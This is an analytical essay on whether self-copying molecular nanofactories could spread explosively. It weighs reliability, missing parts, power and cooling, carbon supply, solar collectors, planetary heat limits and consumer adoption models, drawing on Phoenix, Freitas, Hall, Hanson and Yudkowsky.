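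The paper's plan for spare units gives this step some support. Each of the factory's lowest levels has nine units but needs only eight, so it still works if one fails. Phoenix calculated that this makes each level more reliable than the one below if fewer than 3.2% of the units fail, and less reliable if more do.

The fault rate also has a sharp threshold. With four levels of spares, only about one group in 700 million fails if 1% of the smallest units are faulty, but 86% fail if 5% are faulty. A modest improvement in the smallest units could therefore turn a useless factory into a reliable one, as long as the faults are independent and the factory detects them. Phoenix acknowledged that one burst of radiation might destroy several neighbouring fabricators, in which case the designers would have to move the spares further apart.

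The step is weaker when the error rate is only just adequate. At one error in a billion placements, Merkle's assembler could multiply slowly. But a solid block in Phoenix's factory contains 1.4 billion atoms, so at that rate only a quarter of such blocks would be free of errors. Phoenix's factory stores bad blocks and shuts down the fabricators that made them. This is enough only if placement errors spoil blocks about as rarely as radiation does, which is roughly one block in ten million per cycle. If every misplaced atom spoiled a block, the error rate would have to be about fourteen million times lower than one in a billion.

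Phoenix gave two ways to close this gap. The reactions might be reliable enough on their own, since Drexler had calculated that many of them could go wrong even less often than radiation causes damage. If not, the factory would need a mechanism for finding and discarding bad blocks. Either might work, but building a self-copying assembler would not prove that either did. A small machine that performs adequately makes it more plausible that a large one could perform excellently, but the large machine would still have to meet its own performance thresholds.

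Discarding bad parts also depends on finding them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought Drexler's assumptions in *Nanosystems* were suitably cautious except about debugging. In *total nano domination*, he objects that Drexler assumes a failed component "fails visibly, immediately, and without side effects".

This objection greatly affects the 98% case. A tool of 10,000 atoms contains 100 parts. If tests catch every bad part, every tool works. If they miss one bad part in ten, 82% of the tools work, but only 13% of machines with 1,000 parts do. The factory would also have to test larger assemblies, and somebody would have to find out which faults the tests missed.

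Phoenix and selenite0 argued in 2004 about how reliable nanofactories would be. Phoenix said that a routine mechanical breakdown would require either chemical bonds to break under low strain, which was vanishingly unlikely, or a fault in the design, which engineers could correct. selenite0 answered that trouble would instead come from contaminants in the feedstock, reactive molecules leaking into the vacuum, and fragments breaking off experimental products. On this view, engineers have to make a system reliable by designing it to cope with errors instead of trying to prevent them all.

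selenite0 had the stronger case for an early machine. Phoenix's design deliberately uses little sensing or feedback and has no means of repair, which keeps it simple but leaves it poorly prepared for faults that nobody predicted. A later machine could have better sensors and a long record of past failures to learn from, which is an argument for expecting several generations before the good one.

### The part that has to come from outside

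Without full closure, even a perfectly reliable machine can multiply only as fast as somebody supplies the parts it can't make. Freitas and Merkle call these parts "vitamins", after the nutrients a body needs but can't make.

A high percentage of closure can be misleading. Freitas and Merkle discuss a replicator whose inputs are robots that are already 99.99% complete. It makes more robots, but somebody else has done nearly all the manufacturing, and the inputs might be expensive. At the other extreme, they suggest that a nanofactory working with hydrocarbons might need only two kinds of input, acetylene and one type of vitamin molecule. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) describes the basic difficulty as a trade-off in which simpler inputs require a more complex machine.

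Suppose a nanofactory can make everything except one control chip, and the world's chip plants can supply 100,000 of them a day. With a doubling time of fifteen hours, growth matches Anissimov's forecast for the first ten days. By then there are about 90,000 nanofactories, and they could use more chips than the plants can deliver, so growth becomes linear at 100,000 machines a day. Reaching 200 million takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, instead of eighteen days.

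Faster copying would not help, because the supply of chips already limits how many machines can be built. A stockpile of ten million chips would save only about a hundred days. The chip plants would have to expand. If they doubled their output every year, the number of machines would reach 200 million in about two and a quarter years. To meet Anissimov's schedule, the plants would have to supply about 134 million chips on the last day alone.

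How much this matters depends on the part. If the nanofactory could use an ordinary chip that existing plants were already making at three million a day, those plants could supply the whole population in just over two months, which would still count as a hard take-off. A specialised part with one small supplier would limit growth much more. The nanotubes in Hall's spark machine are a missing part of this kind, and so is skilled labour, since a machine can't make the scientist it needs to help it copy itself.

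The last missing part could therefore turn linear growth into exponential growth. Phoenix claimed that the final 1% of closure would cut the cost of each manufactured feature at least a thousandfold, far exceeding any earlier technological change. selenite0 replied that the first machine to achieve closure would copy itself slowly and make worse products than specialised factories. It would be "an existence proof, not a transformative device", and making it useful would take more time.

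Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from Phoenix, that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need one expensive chip. As that share rose, the machines would gradually become cheaper, and no country would suddenly have self-replication while the others had nothing like it. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that progress would be this smooth, mainly because design and debugging would remain hard after manufacturing had become easy, but he did not think this made the technology safe.

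A price example shows why both views are reasonable. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 when its maker buys all the parts, and parts the machine makes itself cost almost nothing. At 50% closure by value, the bought parts cost $50,000. At 90% they cost $10,000, and at 99% they cost $1,000. Most of the saving comes early and gradually, as Yudkowsky expected. Eliminating the last $1,000 of bought parts saves little more, but it also removes the limit on supply.

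Whether removing that limit causes a sudden take-off depends on how good the machine is by then. If it achieves closure while it is still slow and unreliable, selenite0 is right and little happens at first. If developers have already made it fast and reliable, and a single chip is the only part it can't make, growth could take off suddenly once it learns to make that chip.

### Industrial plants first

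In the later post for the Foresight Institute, Hall no longer assumed that the early machines would be unreliable. Hall argued that billion-dollar industrial plants would make desktop nanofactories long before any desktop machine did, even a good one, because specialised equipment is cheaper and faster at every stage of production. The household machines these plants built could not make another nanofactory, so they would produce zero copies per lifetime, however reliable they were.

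Hall compared this with computing. An ordinary workstation can outperform all the Cray-1 supercomputers ever built, but companies kept building supercomputers, making far larger ones for the same money. Hall expected factories to develop similarly, with large plants always staying ahead of household machines.

Phoenix's design is modular, with eight factories of one size able to combine into a larger one, which is a reason to doubt that plants would have such a long lead over desktop machines. If an industrial plant used the same modules as a desktop machine, anyone who could build the plant would also have most of what they needed to build a self-copying desktop machine. Hall's sequence is more likely if the best plants depend on specialised production lines that don't fit on a desk.

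Hall did expect explosive growth eventually, once the industrial plants were complex enough to build ever larger successors, as in Zeno's Factory. Hall expected this to happen decades after the first nanofactories, and wrote that a separate countertop factory would seem "quaint" by then. Anissimov instead expected the fast phase to begin with the first good desktop machine and to consist largely of copies of it.

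## Would energy, cooling and raw materials stop the growth?

Even if nanofactories copied themselves reliably, each one would need electricity, cooling and carbon. Anissimov described the power requirements as "modest" and carbon as "extremely cheap". But the forecast of 200 million machines in eighteen days uses Phoenix's design, which draws about 200 kilowatts at full speed, as much electricity as 500 people use on average worldwide. Phoenix told selenite0 in their 2004 debate that the machine would not run from an ordinary household outlet.

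### Where the energy goes

Phoenix estimated that making a kilogram of product would take about 140 kilowatt-hours, roughly ten times what a smelter uses to make a kilogram of aluminium. A nanofactory making 4 kg every three hours would therefore draw nearly 190 kilowatts, which Phoenix rounded up to 200.

Friction accounts for about 56 of the 140 kWh. The factory's computers would send instructions by sliding microscopic rods back and forth, and placing a single atom might take 400 bits of instructions. Moving the rods would use about half of the 56 kWh, and the fabricators' moving parts would use the rest. Computing takes another 14 kWh.

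The chemistry also takes about 14 kWh. Atoms release energy as they bond, and a very stiff tool could recover that energy, but a tool that snaps into place turns it into heat. All these losses add up to a little over 80 kWh. Phoenix allowed 140 kWh because several of the losses depend on parts that nobody has designed.

An early machine could be much less efficient. Phoenix assumed fabricators without ratchets or other parts that jump from one position to the next, since every jump wastes energy, but conceded that early designs might have them. Freitas and Merkle calculated that their first-generation assembler would use between about 1,000 and 4,200 kWh per kilogram. They give a figure below 0.03 kWh per kilogram for mills that waste almost no energy.

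Nearly all the electricity becomes heat. To remove it, Phoenix proposed pumping a fluid full of tiny ice capsules through the factory at just under two litres a second, in channels measuring 1 by 16 microns. The pressure needed rises with the square of a channel's length, so Phoenix divided the factory into eight separately cooled slabs, which keeps the pressure to about six atmospheres.

Phoenix put the total at up to 250 kWh per kilogram, including the energy that equipment outside the factory needs to refreeze the ice. A 9.4 kg copy would take up to 2,350 kWh, which costs $235 at ten US cents per kWh. The price of electricity would therefore not prevent copying, but the rate at which it can be supplied might.

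### Building 200 million machines and running them

Two hundred million factories at full speed would draw 40 terawatts, or 40 trillion watts. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to recent shocks* (2026). That is an average of 3.3 terawatts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply at 600 exajoules a year, an average of 19 terawatts. The factories would therefore need twelve times the world's electricity and twice its total energy, not counting the energy for cooling.

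Building the machines would take far less energy than running them. At 2,350 kWh each, 200 million copies would need 470 TWh, about six days of world electricity use. World generation grew by more than 850 TWh in 2025 alone, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*. But with a doubling time of fifteen hours, the factories would build half of the copies in the last fifteen hours, which would take about 16 terawatts, nearly five times the world's average electricity use.

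Suppose the world could spare 100 gigawatts for nanofactories. This is a generous assumption, since the whole increase in generation in 2025 was about that much continuous power. That would power 500,000 factories at full speed, or 300,000 if it also had to run their cooling plants. Growing from one factory to 500,000 takes about 19 doublings, or twelve days.

After that, growth would no longer be exponential. However many machines existed, 100 gigawatts would be enough to build only about a million more a day, and reaching 200 million would take another six and a half months. The power shortage would lengthen Anissimov's eighteen days to about seven months, which is still fast enough to count as a hard take-off.

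The shortage would reduce the output of goods much more. If 200 million machines shared 100 gigawatts, each would have 500 watts, enough to make about 48 grams of product a day. Together they would make 3.5 million tonnes a year, instead of the 2.3 billion tonnes in Anissimov's forecast. Nanofactories could therefore become widespread long before they produced goods in large quantities.

These results depend heavily on efficiency. If the first good nanofactory used as much energy per kilogram as the assembler that Freitas and Merkle described, building 200 million of them with 100 gigawatts would take two to nine years. Inefficiency would end the exponential phase only three to five doublings sooner, but it would lengthen the linear phase in direct proportion.

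Phoenix expected a one-gigawatt power station to power the production of about 12,000 factories a day, each weighing 8 kg, and thought there could be enough for the world's population in a few months. At that rate, making two billion factories, about one per household, in a hundred days would take about 1,700 gigawatts, which is half the electricity the world now uses.

Household wiring would also limit how fast nanofactories could be copied at home. Phoenix thought the design could suit a home if it ran more slowly. A household with 10 kilowatts to spare would need about ten days to supply the energy for one copy, and 28 doublings would take nine months. With 2 kilowatts, roughly what an ordinary socket can supply, each copy would take seven weeks, and 28 doublings would take nearly four years.

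### Carbon

The machines themselves would need little raw material. Two hundred million of them would weigh about 1.9 million tonnes, and the world's oil wells produce that much carbon in around four hours.

But making 2.3 billion tonnes of diamond goods a year would take about 3.1 billion tonnes of natural gas, because diamond is almost pure carbon and natural gas is only about three-quarters carbon by weight. That is roughly the whole world's annual supply, according to the Energy Institute's figures. Using oil instead would take about 2.7 billion of the 4.7 billion tonnes that the world produced in 2025.

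Electricity would run out long before carbon did. If nanofactories and their cooling plants used all the world's electricity, they could make about 114 million tonnes of product a year, and making that much would use only about 5% of the gas.

The price of feedstock depends on its form and purity. Freitas reported that acetylene cost about $18 a kilogram in 2005, largely because the law required special tanks to transport it safely, while propane delivered to a home cost $0.90. At these prices, the feedstock for one copy would cost at most about $200. But Phoenix noted that ultrapure complex chemicals can cost thousands of dollars a gram. Even at $1,000 a gram, the feedstock for one copy would cost more than $9 million, which households could not afford.

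Phoenix thought such prices were unlikely, because the sites that bind the feedstock molecules would also sort them from impurities, and a fabricator would need a final purification stage anyway. Nanofactories might also build compact chemical plants to make their feedstock more cheaply. But Phoenix acknowledged that nobody could estimate the feedstock's cost or supply without a design for the fabricator.

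Air is another possible source of carbon. Equipment could combine its carbon dioxide with water to make acetylene, although Freitas thought authorities might ban private equipment for this because a miniature version could help a machine multiply in the wild. To make 2.3 billion tonnes of carbon products a year, the equipment would have to capture about 8.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, a little over a fifth of the 2025 energy-related emissions given in the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

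### Copying the power supply as well

selenite0's objection, that building each copy's power supply and cooling plant would take most of the time, came out of a disagreement about where the power would come from. The original critique had assumed that each factory would connect to the existing grid and produce as little heat as possible. When Phoenix replied that solar collectors would power the factories once there were thousands of them, selenite0 answered that this support equipment would be heavier and more complicated than the critique had allowed for.

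Phoenix's replies show that some of this equipment could be very light. A spinning diamond rod a tenth of a millimetre thick could carry 200 kilowatts into the factory, and half a cubic millimetre of electrostatic motors could convert that power between electrical and mechanical form. For cooling, Phoenix suggested thermionic devices, which carry heat away in a stream of electrons and work best when thin. But a solar collector can't shrink in the same way, because it has to cover a large area.

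The general rule is that doubling time lengthens with the total mass that the factories must copy. Phoenix's factory makes 4 kg in three hours, so each extra kilogram takes 45 minutes. If a factory needs *m* kilograms of support equipment and makes all of it itself, the time per copy in hours is

T = 15 + 0.75 × m

Twenty kilograms of equipment would double the copying time to thirty hours. A hundred kilograms would raise it to almost four days, and a tonne to about a month.

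### Could nanofactories build their own solar collectors?

Phoenix proposed a lightweight lens that concentrates sunlight onto a diamond cell, which turns the heat into electricity. A square mile of desert receives more than 500 megawatts of sunlight on average, counting nights and seasons. Phoenix expected the collector to convert about half of that, or about 97 watts of electricity per square metre, and thought it could generate as much energy as was used to make it "in only a few days".

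This puts a tight limit on the collector's weight. In three days, a square metre would produce 7 kWh, enough to make about 50 grams of product at 140 kWh per kilogram. The lens, the cell and their supports would together have to weigh no more than that per square metre, which is less than office paper weighs.

Freitas assumed much heavier panels, at about 2,900 kg an acre including supports, or 720 grams per square metre. They would produce only 12.5 watts per square metre, after allowances for night, cloud, the angle of the sun and a conversion efficiency of 50%. If making them took 140 kWh per kilogram, Phoenix's figure, they would need about eleven months to generate that much energy. Freitas put the cost of nanofactory products, including the panels, at $1 a kilogram, but the estimate does not list process electricity separately. At the ten cents per kWh Freitas assumed, that electricity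 would add $14 a kilogram.

The table applies the copying rule to factories that build enough collectors to run at full speed. The last column starts from 500,000 machines, which would use up 100 gigawatts of grid power, and ends when 200 million can all run at once. It leaves out the cooling plant, whose mass is unknown.

| Power source | Extra mass per factory | Time per copy | From 500,000 to 200 million |
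|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited grid power | none | 15 hours | 5 days |
| Phoenix, three-day payback | 100 kg | 4 days | 5 weeks |
| Freitas's panels with Phoenix's output | 1.5 tonnes | 47 days | 13 months |
| Freitas's panels and output | 11.5 tonnes | 1 year | 8.5 years |

Connecting each panel as soon as it was ready would shorten the last three times by up to about 30%, because new panels could help power production of the rest.

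selenite0 was right that the support equipment would take most of the time. Even the lightest collectors weigh eleven times as much as the factory and account for five-sixths of the copying time. But a copy every four days would still be fast enough for a hard take-off. The outcome depends on whether a collector can be almost as light as paper and still survive wind and dust for years, and Freitas's allowance for supports suggests that this would be difficult.

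The collectors also need land. Supplying 40 terawatts would take about 410,000 square kilometres at Phoenix's output, almost the area of California, and 3.2 million at Freitas's, about the area of India. Freitas expected that the demand might drive up the price of vacant land, and that environmentalists might object to the loss of vegetation and to changes in drainage and local weather. A factory far from the desert would need power lines, and any factory that ran at night would need energy storage.

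People or robots would then have to lay the collectors. Solar output rose by a record 600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA. At that pace, adding 40 terawatts would take almost 600 years, but rolls of thin sheeting would be much quicker to install than today's panels. If one worker could lay a hectare a day, covering 410,000 square kilometres in five weeks would take about 1.2 million workers, plus the vehicles to supply them. That would be a huge project, but possible if somebody had already obtained the land.

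A less ambitious plan would put collectors on roofs and lawns. The Foresight Institute's *More energy* suggests a million square kilometres worldwide, or 100 square metres for each of ten billion people. Using Phoenix's figure for output per square metre, that would give each person almost 10 kilowatts, enough for a copy every ten days, while Freitas's figure would give 1.25 kilowatts and a copy every eleven weeks. The post also points out that a cubic millimetre of nanoscale motors could deliver a megawatt, and concludes that nanotechnology is likely to be "energy-starved for the foreseeable future".

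### The planetary heat limit

Nanofactories would heat their surroundings. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, estimated that human machinery could release about a thousand terawatts of heat before it seriously disturbed the Earth's energy balance. He called this "fairly liberal", since climatologists had speculated that twice as much might melt the polar ice caps. Freitas's limit is about fifty times today's waste heat, which averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024).

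Shared among ten billion people, a thousand terawatts is 100 kilowatts each. Freitas assumed that working nanomachinery gives off ten million watts per cubic metre and is about as dense as water, so each person could have about 10 kg of it running continuously. The mass is much less certain than the power, because *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* gives a range of a hundred thousand to a billion watts per cubic metre for nanomachine designs, which would put the allowance anywhere between a tonne and 100 grams.

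One of Phoenix's factories at full speed would use two people's allowances. The world could run five billion of them at once, so 200 million would use 4% of the limit, and reaching the limit would take between four and five more doublings. Freitas also mentioned a stricter limit of about ten terawatts, which people might prefer in order to protect the environment. That was close to the world's energy use at the time, and the world now uses more.

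*Waste Heat and Habitability* finds that solar energy heats a planet less than fossil or nuclear energy does, but still heats it, mainly because collectors darken the surface. The Foresight Institute's *Cool energy* argues that sunlight falling on the ground would have become heat anyway, so the world could use over 3,000 times as much energy without changing the heat balance. But pale ground would have reflected some of that sunlight.

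Suppose desert sand absorbs 65% of sunlight and a solar collector absorbs 95%. The extra 30% becomes heat, so if the collector converts half of all the sunlight into electricity, each watt of electricity adds 0.6 watts of heat to the planet. Freitas's limit would then allow about 1,700 terawatts of solar electricity instead of 1,000, less than one extra doubling. The collectors would cover an area the size of Russia. Darker ground would allow more, because it already absorbs most of the sunlight.

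Shortages of power, cooling equipment and carbon would slow the growth, but people could relieve them by building more power stations, cooling plants and chemical works. The heat limit would cap the number of machines running at once on Earth, but it allows billions of factories to run at full speed, so growth would reach it too late to prevent a hard take-off.

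## Would people and firms adopt nanofactories that quickly?

Even if the world had the power and materials for 200 million nanofactories, somebody would have to want each one and find a place for it. The number in use can grow only as fast as nanofactories are built or as people decide to take them, whichever is slower. Anissimov forecasts that half of American households could adopt nanofactories "in weeks", but he deals almost entirely with how fast they could be built.

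New products usually spread along an S-shaped curve. A few people buy early, sales rise as others see the product in use, and then sales fall because few people who want one are still without it. Marketing researchers often describe this with a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, review the model and its many extensions. If *F* is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, then

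dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

The term 1 − *F* is the share who have yet to buy. The coefficient *p* is the rate at which they buy without regard to anyone else, and *qF* is the extra rate that comes from following existing owners. Solving the equation and setting *F* to one half gives the time by which half of the eventual buyers have bought:

t = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q)

For consumer goods, the usual averages are about 0.03 a year for *p* and 0.38 a year for *q*. At those rates, half of the eventual buyers have the product after about six and a half years, and 90% after nearly twelve.

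The formula doesn't include the speed of manufacture. Suppose 200 million people will eventually want a nanofactory, and the number of machines starts at one and doubles every fifteen hours. At first, about 16,000 people a day ask for one. Supply falls short for eleven days, until there are about 200,000 machines. After that, demand limits how fast they spread. On day eighteen, when there could be 200 million nanofactories, only about 300,000 people have asked for one.

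Demand peaks about six years later at roughly 60,000 machines a day, which 38,000 nanofactories copying themselves around the clock could meet. If the doubling time were a week instead of fifteen hours, supply would take five months to catch up with demand, but the halfway date would be delayed by a few weeks at most.

### How far to trust the averages

The coefficients vary a good deal between products. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles and related the results to the type of innovation, country and estimation method. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* puts the mean of *q* between 0.38 and 0.53, with higher values for industrial and medical innovations than for consumer durables. Raising *q* to 0.53 brings the halfway point forward to 5.3 years.

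Some evidence suggests slower adoption. In the same source, sales take an average of 16 years to peak in developed countries and 19 in developing ones, whereas the usual averages imply a peak after about six years. If *q* is 0.38 and sales peak at 16 years, fewer than one potential buyer in a thousand buys independently in the first year.

Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that consumer durables with a longer gap between development and launch had a lower *p* and a later sales peak. If nanofactories spend decades as laboratory machines, as Hall expected, and follow this pattern, their sales would start slowly. But some products may take a long time to launch because few people want them, in which case low demand, rather than the delay, would explain their slow sales.

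Early sales would also be a poor guide to the final number of owners. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examines how estimates for twelve innovations changed as more sales data came in. On average, a 10% rise in the number of buyers so far went with a 5% rise in the estimated market size and a 10% fall in the estimated *q*.

*F* also leaves out everyone who never buys. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* puts the average market potential at 52% in developed countries and 17% in developing ones. If 52% of American households eventually wanted a nanofactory, reaching half of all households would mean reaching 96% of the buyers, which takes about fourteen years at the usual averages.

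### Why a nanofactory might beat the average

Most of the products behind these averages do one job, while a nanofactory could replace a large part of a household's shopping. In his 2006 study of the personal nanofactory, Freitas assumed that a machine would cost $4,400, that durable goods would become a hundred times cheaper, and that food and other nondurables would become five times cheaper. Durables made up 12.8% of American consumer spending in 2005 and nondurables 29%, so these price cuts would reduce a household's spending by about 36%. A household that spent $50,000 a year would save about $18,000 a year and recover the price of the machine in three months.

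That is probably too optimistic, because Freitas's production cost of $1 a kilogram leaves out about $14 of process electricity. With electricity included, food from a nanofactory would cost three to five times the shop prices Freitas uses, which are $3 to $5 a kilogram, so most of the saving would have to come from durable goods. The machine would still pay for itself in a little under a year, which is very good for a household appliance.

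Self-copying is another reason to expect fast adoption. Nanofactory owners could not only recommend the product, as owners of ordinary products do, but also make a neighbour one for the cost of the inputs. This could make *q* far higher than for any appliance in the historical data.

The table shows how much higher the coefficients would have to be.

| Assumption | p | q | Half of eventual buyers | 90% of eventual buyers |
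|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales peak after 16 years | 0.0009 | 0.38 | 16 years | 22 years |
| Usual averages | 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.5 years | 12 years |
| Upper end of the range for *q* | 0.03 | 0.53 | 5.3 years | 9 years |
| Ten times the usual averages | 0.3 | 3.8 | 8 months | 14 months |
| Thirty times the usual averages | 0.9 | 11.4 | 11 weeks | 5 months |

A hard take-off through household adoption would need coefficients more than ten times the usual ones. An increase that large isn't impossible for a machine that pays for itself in months and that people give to their friends, but it is much larger than the differences between ordinary products.

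A low price might not be enough to make adoption fast. Langrené and colleagues describe a later version of the Bass model in which a multiplier speeds up adoption according to the percentage *change* in price. A nanofactory that starts cheap and stays cheap gets no boost from this multiplier, so its low price could increase adoption only by enlarging the market or raising *p* and *q*. A rapidly falling price can also delay purchases, because people who expect a much better model next month have a reason to wait. Buyers would have that reason repeatedly if nanofactories went through Hall's sequence of ever better designs.

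Usefulness doesn't guarantee adoption either. Langrené and colleagues cite the Dvorak keyboard, introduced in 1932 as a more efficient layout than QWERTY. It never caught on, even after computers removed the jamming problem that QWERTY was meant to solve. A keyboard layout is an extreme case, though, because every typist who switches has to relearn a skill, while a nanofactory might need no more skill to use than a printer.

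### What the tipping point would be

The Bass model has no threshold like Anissimov's "adoption tipping point", which Hall quoted in the Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories*. If *p* is above zero, people start buying on the first day and the product eventually reaches its whole market.

The nearest equivalent is the point at which more people buy because of existing owners than buy independently. This happens when *qF* exceeds *p*, that is, when *F* exceeds *p/q*. At the usual averages, that is about 8% of eventual buyers, reached after almost two years. Nothing abrupt happens there, and adoption takes well over four more years to reach half of eventual buyers.

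In the model, a machine good and cheap enough to cross Anissimov's tipping point would gain a much larger market. This could happen suddenly, for example if a machine that only laboratories can use became one that any household could run. But a larger market doesn't shorten the time it takes to reach half of it. If the market grew from 20,000 laboratories to 200 million households, daily sales would rise ten-thousandfold, but it would still take six and a half years for half of the households to have one.

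In some other models of adoption, each person waits until enough others have adopted, which creates a true threshold. Adoption in these models can surge suddenly, but a good product can also never get beyond a handful of users.

### Five separate assumptions

Even if people wanted what nanofactories make, they might not want nanofactories. Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, separates five assumptions that popular accounts tend to run together. Each scenario adds one to those before it:

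1. Atomic precision: manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them.
2. General plants: general-purpose factories displace most specialised ones.
3. Local production: small general plants in or near homes dominate manufacturing.
4. Over-capacity: these plants are so fast and cheap that they usually sit idle, as home computers do.
5. Self-reproduction: a local plant can copy itself in much less than a year.

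Hanson thought the milder scenarios more likely, though he gave no probabilities. If each of the five assumptions had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five held would be 33%.

The second assumption is about costs. General-purpose computers displaced most special-purpose signal processors, even though the specialised devices were faster and used less energy, because makers could produce the general machines in huge numbers and programming one was usually easier than designing a new device. General factories would displace specialised ones in the same way only if the savings on design and retooling outweighed the extra time, energy and materials they used. Generality also comes in degrees, and a "general" plant might make only furniture, or only mattresses.

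Local production requires almost complete automation, including diagnosing and repairing faults. Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, argued that control over atoms would not provide such automation. A household machine would have to take any design, work out how to make it, check the quality, deal with waste and recover from errors. Hanson thought this would take artificial intelligence far more advanced than any that existed at the time.

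The same essay puts manufacturing at about 15% of GDP, and the physical capital for it at about 5%. Cheap nanofactories would directly save only the 5%, and saving the rest of the 15% depends on automation. Freitas's price cuts save much more because they also remove most of the cost of farming, transport and shops.

Self-reproduction doesn't depend on local production, although Hanson presents the assumptions as if each depended on the one before. A company could run self-copying plants on one fenced site and sell only their products. The number of nanofactories could then grow explosively even if no household owned one.

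### Large plants or home machines

Hanson returned to the question of location in a debate with Yudkowsky. His *Whither Manufacturing?* (2008) bases its main argument for large plants on a rule for processing bulk materials. Output rises with a plant's volume, while the cost of building and running it rises roughly with its surface area, so cost grows as the two-thirds power of output. A plant with a thousand times the output costs a hundred times as much, which cuts the cost per unit tenfold.

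However, products from a few large plants have to travel further, and local plants can offer more variety and deliver sooner. Hanson also pointed out that computing moved from shared machines to personal ones and then partly back, so there is no general trend towards local production.

The case for small nanofactories depends on the claim that they would escape the usual economies of scale. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology just in time nanomanufacturing at home* argues that conventional factories grow large because they start from large, unformed inputs, while a factory that builds atom by atom could be small and work almost anywhere. Dan Clemmensen (1996), in the thread *Re: The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, expected local production to cost less than transport from a central site because an assembler could build whatever tools each job needed. Hanson (1996) replied in the same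 thread that the economy does not depend on raw production efficiency alone, since firms also pay to invent, retool for and market products.

In Phoenix's design, most of the factory's mass is in fabricators that all work at the same speed, so a factory a thousand times larger would need about a thousand times as many. This gives some support to the case for small plants, because the two-thirds rule would apply mainly to the cooling plant, power supply and feedstock purification equipment.

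Freitas's prices give a rough idea of how much a large plant could save. The machine accounts for only $0.10 of the $1 it costs to make a kilogram of goods, so even a tenfold saving on equipment is worth only nine cents. Buying propane wholesale at $0.31 a kilogram, instead of $0.90 delivered to a home, saves another 59 cents. A central plant would therefore save about 68 cents a kilogram, plus whatever it saved on electricity. That is usually more than the cost of bulk freight but less than the cost of delivering one small parcel to a home. On these figures, large plants would supply goods that people buy in bulk, and a home or neighbourhood machine could be the better choice for small, urgent or unusual items.

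Hall claims in the post for the Foresight Institute that large plants would always stay ahead of countertop machines, but this claim is about total output, not cost. A factory that costs a million times as much as a countertop machine needs less capital per item only if it makes more than a million times as many goods. Hall's comparison with supercomputers shows that large machines remain in use alongside small ones, but people still bought billions of small computers.

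In reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky suggested that households could keep "nanoblocks", prefabricated units that rearrange themselves into different objects on demand. He expected this to make production more local and design more global. Large plants could make the blocks, and the home machine would only have to assemble them, so that machine might be unable to copy itself.

### Why sellers would forbid copying

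Freitas's 2006 study assumes that the share of households with a nanofactory in a developed country rises steadily from zero to almost 100% over 20 years. Half of the households would have one after ten years, which is slower than the Bass averages imply. Freitas chose the 20-year period to study the effect on prices and offered no model of adoption to support it.

The study's argument about copying is more substantial. It estimates that a company could make a nanofactory for about $10 and sell it for $4,400, with the difference covering marketing, service, insurance, legal costs and profit. If customers could copy the machine, each of them could undercut the company. In a country of 100 million households, if copying started after the first million sales, the company would collect $4.4 billion instead of $440 billion.

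Freitas therefore assumed that sellers would not allow a nanofactory to make nanofactories, and expected the owners of existing industries to resist any that could, because such machines would threaten their products too. He compared this with farming, where the product also copies itself and large companies survive partly by selling farmers new seed each season. Sellers could also give the machines away and charge a subscription for designs, as some phone companies gave away handsets. That could speed up adoption considerably, but the company would still control every copy.

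A single producer might also charge far more than $4,400. If a tenth of those 100 million households would pay $50,000, the company would earn more from them than from selling to all 100 million at $4,400, and nine households in ten would go without. The company might earn even more by keeping the machines and selling what they make. Freitas's nanofactory makes about 4,400 kg of goods a year, and good shoes cost about $100 a kilogram. If the company sold shoes at half that price, each machine would bring in more than $200,000 a year until the demand for shoes was met.

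This depends on one company, or a few that cooperate, controlling the design. If many companies compete, one of them might permit copying to win customers from the rest. A government, charity or group of hobbyists with a working design would have no sales to protect and could give it away. The commercial motive is therefore a good reason to expect the first sellers to forbid copying, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody will ever allow it. How well technical locks could enforce a ban is a separate question.

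### Designs, approval and installation

Few people or firms would buy a nanofactory without designs for products worth making. Hanson expected design, regulation and marketing to account for most of the cost of goods once manufacturing plants were cheap, as they do for software and music. Home machines would let hobbyists design products, as personal computers let hobbyists write programs, so the number of designs could grow with the number of owners. That growth would help later buyers much more than the first ones.

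Requiring safety approval once for each model would delay its launch, but sales could then proceed at full speed. Inspecting every machine would slow the spread itself. Freitas listed registration, regular safety inspections and compulsory insurance among the likely costs of owning a nanofactory. He estimated that all such charges, including taxes and licence fees, would come to $0.20 or more per kilogram of product. For a machine that makes 4,400 kg a year, that is at least $880 a year, a fifth of its purchase price.

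Installation takes labour at every address. Freitas assumed that a utility would pipe acetylene or propane into each home. Even if every household ordered a machine on the first day, crews connecting 50,000 homes a day would take five and a half years to reach 100 million, which is close to the Bass halfway time. Bottled gas would avoid most of this work, at a higher price. Each house would also need room for the power and cooling equipment that selenite0 emphasised.

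These delays partly overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. For example, a household can wait for its gas connection while engineers finish designing the product it wants. But a hard take-off needs every delay to be short, because the longest one limits how quickly people can adopt nanofactories.

### Growth without customers

A single owner could avoid most of these obstacles by keeping the nanofactories instead of selling them. Consumers would not have to adopt the machines, and they could buy familiar products, such as cheaper shoes, without deciding what they think of nanotechnology. A commercial owner would still need buyers, so its output could outgrow its market, though a military owner would not have this limit.

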